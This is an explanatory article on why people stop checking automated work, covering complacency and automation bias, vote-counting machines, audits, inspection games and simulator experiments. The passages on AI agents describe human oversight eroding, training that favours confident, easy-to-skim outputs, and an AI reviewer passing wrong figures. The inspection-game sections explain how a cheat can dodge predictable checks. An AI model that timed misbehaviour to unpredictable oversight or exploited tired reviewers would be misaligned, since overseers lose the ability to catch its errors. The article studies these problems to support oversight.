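# Why people stop checking automated work, and what this means for election audits and recounts

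## What it means to check a machine, and how votes are counted and checked

A clerk who adds a column of figures by hand has to read every figure, but a clerk who signs off a computer's total can do so without reading any. Both sheets are signed, and anyone who sees them later will assume that a person checked the sum. Whether the clerk checked the computer's total depends on the clerk, how busy the morning was, and perhaps how long it has been since anyone found a mistake in the computer's work.

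In cockpits, hospitals, software companies and polling places, machines do work that people are supposed to check. Checking matters most for silent errors, which set off no alarm and are found only if someone looks for them. For example, a ballot scanner that credits votes to the wrong candidate doesn't hold up the queue the way a jammed one does. Elections in the United States are a good place to study the problem because machines count nearly all the votes and state laws specify who has to check the count.

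### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its risk of error warrants, usually after it has performed well for a while. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong.

Suppose the clerk's program totals expense claims and highlights the doubtful ones. After six months without a bad total, the clerk stops opening the receipts. This failure to check is complacency, and it lets through a claim for $840 on a hotel bill of $480. A colleague handling the same claim reads $480 on the bill but approves the $840 on the screen, reasoning that the program is usually right. This is automation bias, specifically what researchers call an error of commission. They would call it an error of omission if the colleague had noticed the mismatch and let it pass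 only because the program had not highlighted the claim.

So the complacent clerk never saw the evidence, while the biased clerk saw it and followed the machine. Real cases are often harder to classify because an outsider can rarely tell whether someone saw a number or merely had it on the desk. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Both problems occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

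Complacency means checking a machine less closely than the risk warrants, so a low or falling amount of checking is not complacency by itself. If the program gets one claim in a million wrong, a clerk who opens one receipt in fifty may be spending the time sensibly. To judge whether the clerk is complacent, one has to know how often the program errs and how much harm a missed error does. When errors are silent, nobody knows the error rate unless somebody has been checking.

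"Checking" can also mean monitoring, verification or auditing. Monitoring happens live, as when a pilot watches an autopilot or an election worker watches a scanner take in ballots. Verification means checking finished output before anyone acts on it, as a voter does by reading a printed ballot before putting it in the box. An audit comes afterwards and usually covers a sample. For example, county officials might pull some ballots a week after the election and compare them with the machine's totals.

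These jobs fail in different ways. Monitoring requires attention for hours while almost nothing happens. Verification takes a minute or two, and the most common failure is skipping it. In an audit, a rule fixes how many ballots the staff must examine, so lapses of attention do less damage. The weak points of an audit are the rule, which may require very little checking, and what officials do when the numbers don't match. A finding about pilots' attention therefore can't be applied to county audits without further argument.

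### Two reasons for missing an error

The checking rate is the share of a machine's outputs that a person actually examines. The detection rate is the share of all errors present that people find. A simple identity connects them:

detection rate = checking rate × success rate among those who check

In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) had 108 people from the Houston area vote in a mock election on a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints the voter's choices on a paper ballot for counting. The screen showed each person's true choices, but the experimenters had altered at least one vote on every printout. Only 25 people (23.1 percent) examined the printout, and 19 of those 25 (76 percent) noticed something wrong. The overall detection rate was therefore 19 of 108, or 17.6 percent.

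People seem to be fairly good at spotting altered ballots but seldom try, so the 17.6 percent detection rate is misleading on its own. Getting more people to check could therefore help more than making checkers better at it. If all 25 people who checked had caught the change, the detection rate would have risen only to 23.1 percent. If all 108 had checked and caught it as often as those 25 did, the rate would have reached 76 percent, though that is optimistic, since people who look only because they were told to may look less carefully. Reminders did make a large difference to whether people looked, as 44 percent examined the printout when given written and spoken instructions to check, compared with 2 percent without them.

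Reminders help much less when people already look at the printout but miss the error. Those people need a more readable printout, a shorter list to compare, or better training. Kortum and colleagues varied the design and length of the ballot, but with only 25 checkers they could not establish that either affected whether people found the error.

The identity holds exactly only if people examine faulty outputs as often as sound ones. That is a fair assumption for silent errors and random checks, but a clerk who opens only the large claims will catch more errors than the formula predicts if the errors are in large claims, and fewer if they are in small ones. The result also depends on whether ballots or votes are counted. In the Houston experiment, some ballots had 40 percent of their contests altered, and a participant who noticed one alteration counted as a success. The 17.6 percent is a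 share of altered ballots, and the share of altered votes that people noticed could be lower.

Either factor can change over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes a reviewer who has not followed events, a reviewer who defers to the aid, and a reviewer whose skill has faded. Faded skill lowers the success rate even if the reviewer examines everything. In the paper's closest example, hospitals introduced AI to help find adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, during colonoscopies. Afterward, the adenoma detection rate in procedures done without the AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Doctors were still doing the examinations, so a lower checking rate, in the plain sense, cannot explain the fall. Lost skill might, though Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational and cannot rule out changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

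### Three claims about people and institutions

The worry about automated work usually combines three claims, and they need different data.

One claim is that people check automated work less than they check manual work. Testing it requires a manual baseline, in which comparable people check the same task with the same errors, but a human produces the output instead of a machine. The Houston experiment had no such group, because nobody marked a ballot by hand and then had a chance to reread it. The 23 percent may therefore be how often people reread any form they have just filled in.

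Another claim is that people check less as time passes. Most discussions of complacency assume this, but testing it requires measuring the same people on the same machine repeatedly. The 108 participants each voted once, so the experiment could not show whether their low checking rate followed a decline. If checking starts high and declines, the task is to maintain it, but if it is low from the start, the procedure needs to be redesigned before anyone relies on it.

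The last claim is that institutions also cut back their checks as a machine builds up a good track record. Testing this requires records, over years, of what the institution actually examined. Elections have a partial record, which at first seems to contradict the claim. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, California mandated audits of the vote count in the 1960s, but fewer than 25 states had followed by 2008. The number reached 34 in 2016 and 44 in 2020. Today only Nebraska has no such statute, and its secretary of state works with counties to audit anyway.

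However, that is only a count of laws. A state can keep its audit law for decades while the sample stays tiny or the staff rush through it. The period also opened with a national scandal over ballot counting in Florida in the 2000 presidential election, which MIT Election Lab credits with speeding up the spread of audits. Complacency is supposed to follow a long run without trouble, so this period is a poor test of it.

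### How machines count votes

Very few American jurisdictions still count all their ballots by hand, and those that do often have fewer than 1,000 registered voters. The rest count by machine, but they differ in whether a machine also marks the ballot and whether any paper record exists. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts hand-marked paper ballots at 69 percent for 2026, ballot-marking devices at 27 percent, and direct-recording machines, which store votes in computer memory, at 4 percent.

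With hand-marked paper, the voter fills in an oval or a box, and an optical scanner reads the sheet. MIT Election Lab's *Voting technology* describes two arrangements. In many polling places, voters feed their own ballots into a scanner on top of a ballot box. The scanner can flag mistakes, such as votes for too many candidates, and some models let the voter correct them. When the polls close, workers print the totals. Other jurisdictions send the ballots to a central office. About 80 percent of jurisdictions run their mail ballots through batch-fed scanners, which take hundreds a minute from a stack. In both arrangements, the computer only counts marks that the voter made by hand.

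A voter using a ballot-marking device makes choices on a computer, which marks them on a paper ballot. Manufacturers developed these devices after the Help America Vote Act of 2002 required every polling place to let voters with disabilities vote privately and independently. According to Verified Voting's *Voting Equipment*, some jurisdictions began giving them to all in-person voters in 2014, and the practice was widespread by 2020. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina are among the states that offer them most broadly. If the device prints a name other than the one the voter touched, the ballot is wrong before it reaches any scanner, and only the voter can know that it is wrong.

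Some of these devices print a summary of the voter's choices in words, along with a barcode or QR code that the scanner counts. The voter can read the words but not the code. Georgia votes this way, and *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026) reported in June that the state's legislature had put off any change until 2028. Officials who later compare the words with the machine's count can detect codes that didn't match the words, but not words that didn't match what the voter wanted.

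Direct-recording machines write each vote straight into memory, and only some have a printer that shows the voter a paper record. Uncheckable counts are older than computers. The mechanical lever machines that spread from the 1890s advanced a counter with each vote and kept no record of individual choices, and Verified Voting notes that 20.7 percent of registered voters still used them in 1996. Direct-recording machines spread quickly after 2000, helped by federal money, then declined as computer scientists objected to them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 would use machines with no paper backup.

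Only Louisiana still has such machines, according to MIT Election Lab and Sherman (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The Bipartisan Policy Center labels its whole 4 percent "paperless", which seems to conflict with this. Indiana and Tennessee also still use direct-recording machines widely, so the figure probably includes some machines that print a paper record.

The National Academies' *New Report Identifies Steps to Secure Americans’ Votes* (2018) called for human-readable paper ballots in every election by 2020. The current voluntary federal guidelines for voting equipment also require an auditable paper record. This requirement is based on software independence, the principle that an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Old equipment will remain in use for a while, though. Michigan Public's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment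 will take years and billions of dollars* (2026) explains that states and local governments buy their own machines, on their own budgets and schedules.

### Audits and recounts

Election officials in every state test their equipment before each election. These tests catch a scanner with bad settings, but they are less effective against faults that appear later or against malicious software. Kortum and colleagues point out that such software could read the system clock and print correct ballots until the polls open. The equipment therefore needs to be checked again after people have voted.

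A post-election audit is a check of some ballots or procedures after an election, whether or not anyone disputes the result. *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) describes it as a test of whether the equipment worked properly or officials followed the correct procedures. An audit limited to procedures may not involve counting any votes. In a tabulation audit, officials compare paper records with the voting system's totals, often for a subset of the ballots. Anyone who chose that subset, or knew it in advance, could leave those ballots alone and tamper with others. After the 2022 midterms, Pennsylvania officials rolled ten-sided dice to produce a random 20-digit number that counties used to determine which batches to pull.

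Thirty-six states require audits that MIT Election Lab classes as traditional. Seven require risk-limiting audits, which examine randomly drawn paper ballots and have a set minimum chance of leading to a full hand count if the reported winner is wrong. Verified Voting's *Audits* says that a well-designed audit of paper ballots provides evidence for a correct outcome and lets officials correct a wrong one.

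A recount is a second count of all the ballots in a contest, by hand or by machine, done because the law requires it or an entitled party requests it. The usual trigger is a close result, even if every machine worked perfectly. Arizona law, for example, requires a recount when the two leading candidates are within half a percent of the total vote. An audit happens regardless of the margin, so a contest decided by twenty points on a faulty scanner may be audited but never recounted. An audit that fails to confirm the outcome may also lead to a partial recount or a full hand count.

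Audits and recounts are of little use without paper. If a machine stores votes only in memory, a recount adds up the same stored numbers and produces the same total, whether or not it is correct. Paper gives officials a record that the software cannot change later, and federal law requires them to keep it for 22 months after a federal election in case they need it for a recount or an investigation.

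The paper ballots also have to be correct. A hand-marked ballot shows what the voter marked, but one from a marking device shows what the computer printed, so it is good evidence of the voter's choice only to the extent that voters read it before casting it. If most voters don't, officials can audit every ballot in the county, find that the scanners counted each one correctly, and still confirm the wrong winner.

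## Why people check less: the theories

Researchers have never agreed on one explanation for why people check automated work less than they should. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton found explanations based on effort, trust, vigilance, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing), and thought the theory was still unclear. Five accounts include most of the proposed explanations. They differ on whether checking should decline over time or be low from the first day.

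### Whether a check is worth its cost

The simplest account is that people weigh what a check costs against what it might save. A check pays when

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss from a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes a clerk one minute and catches four errors in five, and a missed error takes 200 minutes to fix. Checking saves time overall if the error probability is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 1 in 160. If the machine gets one output in 50 wrong, the one-minute check avoids an average of 3.2 minutes of correction. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the check avoids only about ten seconds, so signing without checking takes the clerk less time on average.

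But the clerk doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it from experience. One method is the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which assumes that every error rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before any checks. After n checks that found s errors, the estimated chance of an error in the next output is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no errors found, that is one half before the first check, 1 in 12 after ten checks and 1 in 102 after a hundred. The clerk stops checking after 158 clean checks, when the estimate reaches 1 in 160.

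A more careful clerk would allow for errors that checks miss and stop at about check 198. Finding a single error has a larger effect. Under the simple rule, the clerk would then continue until check 318.

This imaginary clerk checks everything for months and then nothing. Real people presumably change less abruptly, but on this account their checking should fall as a clean record grows, recover after a discovered error, and rise when checks take less effort or errors do more harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, similarly treats skimming as a decision that weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. It cites studies in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

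Whether checking is worthwhile depends on whose loss is counted. If the clerk bears only a tenth of the loss, checking is worthwhile for the clerk only when the chance of an error is above 1 in 16, and 14 clean checks are enough to make the clerk stop. An employer could offer a bonus for each error found, but the bonus has to grow as the machine improves. For a clerk who bears none of the loss, it must be worth more than 125 minutes of the clerk's time if the machine errs once in 100 outputs, and more than 1,250 minutes if it errs once in 1,000. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

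The flaw in the clerk's reasoning is that once the checking stops, no new evidence arrives, so the estimated error rate stays at 1 in 160 whatever happens to the machine. A software update could raise the true rate to 1 in 20, and the clerk would keep signing. The clerk counted only the chance of catching an error in this particular output, but a check also shows whether the machine is still reliable. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI system's work, and in that model this second benefit matters more as errors become rarer.

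The clerk could keep checking one output in 50 at random, which takes almost no effort but is slow to reveal a problem. After the bad update, about 1,250 outputs would go by on average before the clerk caught the first error, and about 60 other errors would have gone through by then.

A clean record of 158 checks is also weaker evidence than it looks. A machine that errs once in 80 outputs, twice the break-even rate, has about one chance in five of passing 158 of the clerk's checks without a caught error. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that the number of clean checks needed to be 95 percent confident that a machine is below the break-even rate is roughly three divided by that rate. In Lijo's example, the break-even rate is 0.85 percent, so someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors. The clerk would need about 480 clean checks, even if the checks never missed an error.

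People may also misread the evidence they get. In *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, Innes-Jones describes research by Dillon and Tinsley, who found that managers who had experienced a near miss tended to think the hazard less likely than other managers did, and made riskier decisions. Innes-Jones expects caution to decline gradually in this way until an accident temporarily restores it.

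All this fits people who use a machine every day better than it fits voters. Someone who uses a ballot-marking device once or twice a year can't have built up 158 clean checks, so if few voters read the printout, it isn't because they have seen the device work correctly many times. They may have trusted the device from the start, or thought that one altered vote would hardly matter.

### Attention and competing tasks

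People can also check a machine's work less without deciding to. Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model of complacency and automation bias begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to monitor less closely than the task requires. This tendency depends on the machine, especially how reliable and consistent it has been, on the person's attitudes to technology, and on circumstances such as workload. When the tendency is strong, the person's attention moves to other work and away from the data that would reveal an error. The machine is usually right, so this usually does no harm and the habit gets stronger, but it weakens when the person notices a failure.

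A poll worker may be expected to watch a ballot scanner while also answering questions, handing out pens and keeping the line moving. Because voters with questions need a response and the scanner doesn't unless it jams, the worker may have almost stopped looking at it by midmorning without noticing the change.

The attention account and the cost-benefit account both predict that people check less after automation has performed well, but they differ about workload. If neglect comes from competition for attention, taking away a poll worker's other duties should help more than a lecture about the importance of scanners. The attention account also covers people who check but often miss errors because they look at the evidence without taking it in.

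Attention also fades when people have only one thing to watch. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A more recent commentary, *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, calls perfect vigilance impossible at any task. This decline happens within a single shift, so a break or a change of duty ought to help. It has little bearing on a voter who holds a paper ballot for a minute.

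### Relying on the other checker

Two people often share responsibility for the same output, and each may assume that the other has checked it. Suppose two clerks each catch 80 percent of the errors in the work they examine, and their mistakes are independent. If both examine everything, together they miss only 4 percent of errors. If each examines an independently chosen random half and trusts the other for the rest, together they catch 64 percent, less than the 80 percent that one clerk would catch by examining everything.

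Checking less can seem reasonable to each clerk. If the first clerk already catches 80 percent of errors, a second check can catch only the remaining 20 percent, so it is worthwhile only when the machine errs more than once in 32 outputs, which is five times the original threshold. If each clerk reasons this way about the other, neither checks.

The other checker can be a machine or a piece of equipment. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that people may treat an automated aid as a teammate and put in less effort, as members of a group sometimes do. Innes-Jones gives the example of people working at height, who may take more risks when they have fall protection, and recommends disguising safety measures where possible so that people stay careful.

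Under this theory, checking can be low even before the machine has a track record, and it should rise when people learn that nobody else will look. Elections encourage this kind of reliance because they have many layers of checks. A voter may not check the printout because they believe officials will audit the ballots, while officials may take the lack of complaints from voters as a sign that the printouts were right.

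The 4 percent figure also depends on the checkers making different mistakes. If both have the same blind spots, they miss the same 20 percent, and the second check adds nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that check other AI systems. Errors can increase while the amount of verified work appears stable, because the checker misses the errors that the first system makes.

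### Skills that fade

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about control rooms in industrial plants. Automation left the operators with two jobs, checking that the system worked and taking over when it didn't. Bainbridge argued that a better system makes both jobs harder.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator controls the process like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel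 for this, but someone responding to an emergency doesn't have that time. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which takes more skill to handle than a normal day does.

A company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator does, then, ironically, asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Having the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

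When people lose skill at checking, they can end up checking less often as well as catching fewer errors. If the clerk's catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, the break-even error rate doubles to 1 in 80, and checks that used to be worthwhile no longer are. The damage may also take a generation to show. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills their successors would never acquire. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a modern version of this concern, in which AI takes over the junior work that used to train future checkers.

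Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

How far this applies outside control rooms is uncertain. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found that people who rely on successful automation can lose their knowledge of the process. But they note that most of this research concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and they question how much of it carries over to offices. In elections, the idea seems more relevant to county staff, who may go years without counting ballots by hand, than to voters, because using a touchscreen doesn't make people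 less able to read their own choices on paper.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent wants the job done but must also approve its steps. The agent produces plans, logs and results faster than anyone can read them, and its frequent requests for permission wear down the person's attention until they approve by reflex. They also do less of the work that would keep their judgment sharp.

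AI systems add a feedback loop that the plants Bainbridge described did not have, because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate these systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make checking even harder for the next reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that the effects are modest and will pass as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine only gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorize as it runs, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong or encourage unwarranted trust, and that reading them takes the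 same attention that long sessions use up. The third is that alignment, meaning training that makes AI systems do what people intend, will remove the need for oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval is only as good as the approvals.

The reply about adaptation has weaker evidence than the other two. It relies on users' own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The people in that study were using AI to do their own work, which is different from overseeing automated work. To show that overseeing causes the damage, researchers would have to follow overseers over time and compare them with similar people who did the work themselves.

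One of their proposed remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. That seems less likely if reviewers know some errors are tests. Planted errors can also be used to estimate the share of errors reviewers catch when real errors give no visible sign. For the clerk, one planted error per 100 outputs would keep the error rate above 1 in 160, so checking would stay worthwhile as long as missing a planted error had consequences.

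### Errors that someone intends

An accidental fault doesn't wait for the clerk to stop looking, but a thief might. Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and another party decides whether to cheat. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyzes a state that has signed an arms-control treaty and is tempted to break it. Honesty brings the state nothing extra. Cheating brings a gain if it goes undetected and a penalty if inspectors detect it. With a detection probability of P, the average return from cheating is

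(1 − P) × gain − P × penalty

The expected gain from cheating is negative when P, the probability of detection, is greater than gain/(gain + penalty). If someone would gain 100 by altering a vote count and lose 300 when caught, P has to exceed 25 percent for cheating to be a losing bet. If every check were certain to find the alteration, officials would have to check with a probability above 25 percent. If checks catch only 80 percent of alterations, that probability has to be above about 31 percent.

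Avenhaus also uses the game to explain why inspectors check less, using the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If every passenger pays, each check costs money and brings in no fines, so the transport company saves money by stopping the checks. Passengers then stop paying. In the only stable outcome, inspectors check some rides and some passengers don't pay. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60 euros, inspectors should check one ride in 20.

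Munich's figures were close to what the formula requires, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and got away in time.

In the formula, the required inspection rate depends only on the gain from cheating and the penalty for it, so a hundred clean inspections don't change it. Clean inspections are also what one would expect if inspections deter cheating. An official who applied Laplace's rule to them would conclude that they were a waste of money and end them, which would make cheating safe. A cheat could bring this about by behaving well for 158 rounds.

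The checks also have to be unpredictable. In *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, Jamroga (2023) studies electronic voting systems that let voters test the device that encrypts their votes. The device commits to an encrypted ballot, which the voter either casts or has opened for inspection. Inspection spoils the ballot, so the voter has to start again. If voters always inspect two ballots and cast the third, a corrupt device can encrypt the first two honestly and alter the third. Culnane and Teague had argued that election authorities could give voters no sensible rule for randomizing their checks. Jamroga disagrees and defends a simple rule in which voters inspect the first ballot with a fixed probability and, if they do, cast the second.

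Officials don't have to keep the checking rate secret. In *Audit Games* (2013), an inspector, such as a hospital looking for employees snooping in health records, commits to a policy before the adversary responds. The inspector does better this way than in any equilibrium without the commitment. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) also assumes that an attacker adapts to how officials check an election. A county can announce that it will examine 5 percent of its batches, as long as nobody can predict which ones.

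Deterrence works only if the cheat fears the penalty. A foreign government beyond the reach of any court may face almost no penalty, in which case deterring it would require a detection probability close to 100 percent. Against such an attacker, a check is useful mainly because it lets officials correct the result.

### When is low checking complacent?

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to calling operators complacent. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Someone with ten displays to watch can't look at them all at once, and even the best schedule of glances will miss some failures. A missed error therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a critic has to work out the optimal rate of looking and show that the person looked less often than that.

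*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal pattern of looking for a flight simulation and compares it with data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimal pattern, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. The result depends on the model's assumptions about costs, under which the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. The clerk's calculation would give a different optimum because it depends entirely on the error rate.

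Parasuraman and Manzey accept much of the objection. Under their working definition, as Innes-Jones summarizes it, people are complacent when they monitor an automated system less often than is optimal and this visibly affects performance. The definition is fair to operators, but it applies only where somebody knows how much monitoring is optimal. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather drop complacency as a cause of accidents and look at components such as diverted attention and poor decisions. Innes-Jones prefers to talk about how people perceive and tolerate risk. That may reduce the blame, but investigators would still need to know the actual risk.

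When the error rate is uncertain, there is a case for checking too much rather than too little. In Lijo's main example, a worker who thinks an unreliable AI system errs a tenth as often as it does loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the later consequences of missed errors. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about seven minutes. Lijo also had an AI reviewer underestimate the error rate in the same way. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it passed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5 percent. People may not respond as sharply.

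Moray and Inagaki's point about design is particularly relevant to voters, because the rate of checking that is best for one person may be far too low for the institution that depends on them. A voter who skips the printout risks one vote, which will almost certainly not decide anything, and may be right that rereading 40 contests isn't worth the time. But the county risks the whole result, so if it needs more voters to check their printouts, it has to make checking easier or find another way to catch errors.

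## Laboratory experiments on people supervising machines and AI

Unlike employers and election officials, experimenters know where the errors are because they planted them, so they can directly measure the share that people catch. They can also have some people do a task with a machine and others do it without one. Their experiments are usually short, though, because few volunteers stay longer than an afternoon.

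### Watching a clock

The oldest experiments did not involve automation. The Royal Air Force suspected that people watching for rare signals got worse as the watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback all helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

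Mackworth's volunteers had no other work to draw them away from the clock and no machine to watch it for them. They kept checking it but became less successful at it. This decline doesn't happen on every task. On a simulated radar screen with 16 targets, people took longer and longer to notice critical signals over two hours, but with four or eight targets they showed no decline.

### A flight simulator with unreliable automation

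In the classic experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*) gave 24 adults a machine to rely on as they worked on three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four temperature and pressure meters for malfunctions. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a meter's pointer moved away from its normal position, which counted as a malfunction.

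A computer program did most of the work on the meters. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the program corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

Everyone first practiced all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then said that the program would take over the meters so people should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but that it was not completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed. In the constant-reliability group, the program always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half the people and 9 of 16 for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The experiment ran for four half-hour sessions, and the program stopped working for the last 20 minutes.

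In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the malfunctions missed by the program they caught, but they differed in every block after that. The variable group was catching more than 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The constant group improved when the program stopped working altogether, but never reached the variable group's level.

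Both groups had caught most malfunctions when they worked by hand, so the difference did not come from ability. The variable group also did about as well as the constant group on the joystick and fuel tasks, so it did not monitor better by neglecting them.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments of this kind. After about 20 minutes under automation, they found a substantial gap in detection between programs with constant and varying reliability. When watching the meters was the only task, people caught the program's misses very efficiently, whether its reliability varied or not. This supports the attention account, in which competing work causes neglect. It also suggests that a poll worker with no other duties could watch a scanner quite well, at least for a while.

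The 1992 flight simulation results look more like a quick drop in performance at the handover than a gradual loss of alertness. The constant group was good at the task by hand, poor at it soon after the program took over, and still poor an hour later. The gap between the groups widened mainly because the variable group improved. The instruction to concentrate on the other two tasks may have caused some of the drop, but both groups heard it, so it can't explain the difference between them.

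The constant group also did about as badly when the program missed two malfunctions in ten minutes as when it missed seven. Someone weighing the effort of checking against the risk of missing a malfunction would have watched the worse program much more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues explained their results using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. But the experiment had so few people at each level of reliability that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even the better program missed one malfunction in eight, a rate that would be unacceptable in a ballot scanner. The researchers suspected that complacency would also be a problem with automation more than 99 percent reliable, but they did not test this.

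Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students did a similar set of tasks after filling in a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, such as whether cash machines save time. Students who scored high on "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring the automated system. However, they were also worse at the manual tracking task, and they tended to report more boredom and absent-mindedness in everyday life. If they had left the monitoring to the machine, they should have had more attention for the tracking. The questionnaire may therefore identify people who are inattentive in general.

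### The same events with and without an aid

Everyone in the main part of the 1992 experiment had automation, so the results give only a rough idea of how people would have done without it. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a more direct comparison, apparently the same experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

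The flights contained 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students who had the aid that it could fail either way, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. (Elsewhere the report implies a miss rate of 35 percent for students with the aid, which doesn't match this average.) Besides these errors of omission, students with the aid made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

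Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would still raise their total score until it was wrong on about one event in five. But that calculation counts all errors equally. An aid could raise the average score and still do more harm than good if it introduced the errors that mattered most.

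On average, the students thought the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who said that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These results fit the theory that people relax because someone or something else is also checking, but not the theory that they stop checking because they believe the machine rarely fails.

The same events occurred in both groups, so this experiment is strong evidence that people can miss more events with automation than without it. It is weaker evidence about how this changes over time, because the published averages combine all eight flights.

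Professional pilots can make similar errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. The pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action as well as locating the ice.

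### Training, a second person and early failures

People may miss errors because they leave the work to the aid, so Skitka tested whether firmly telling them to check it would help. The experiment had 144 students use the same kind of simulation. Some were told that they could verify the aid's output, some that they had to, and a third group was told to verify it and also taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the screen showed the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

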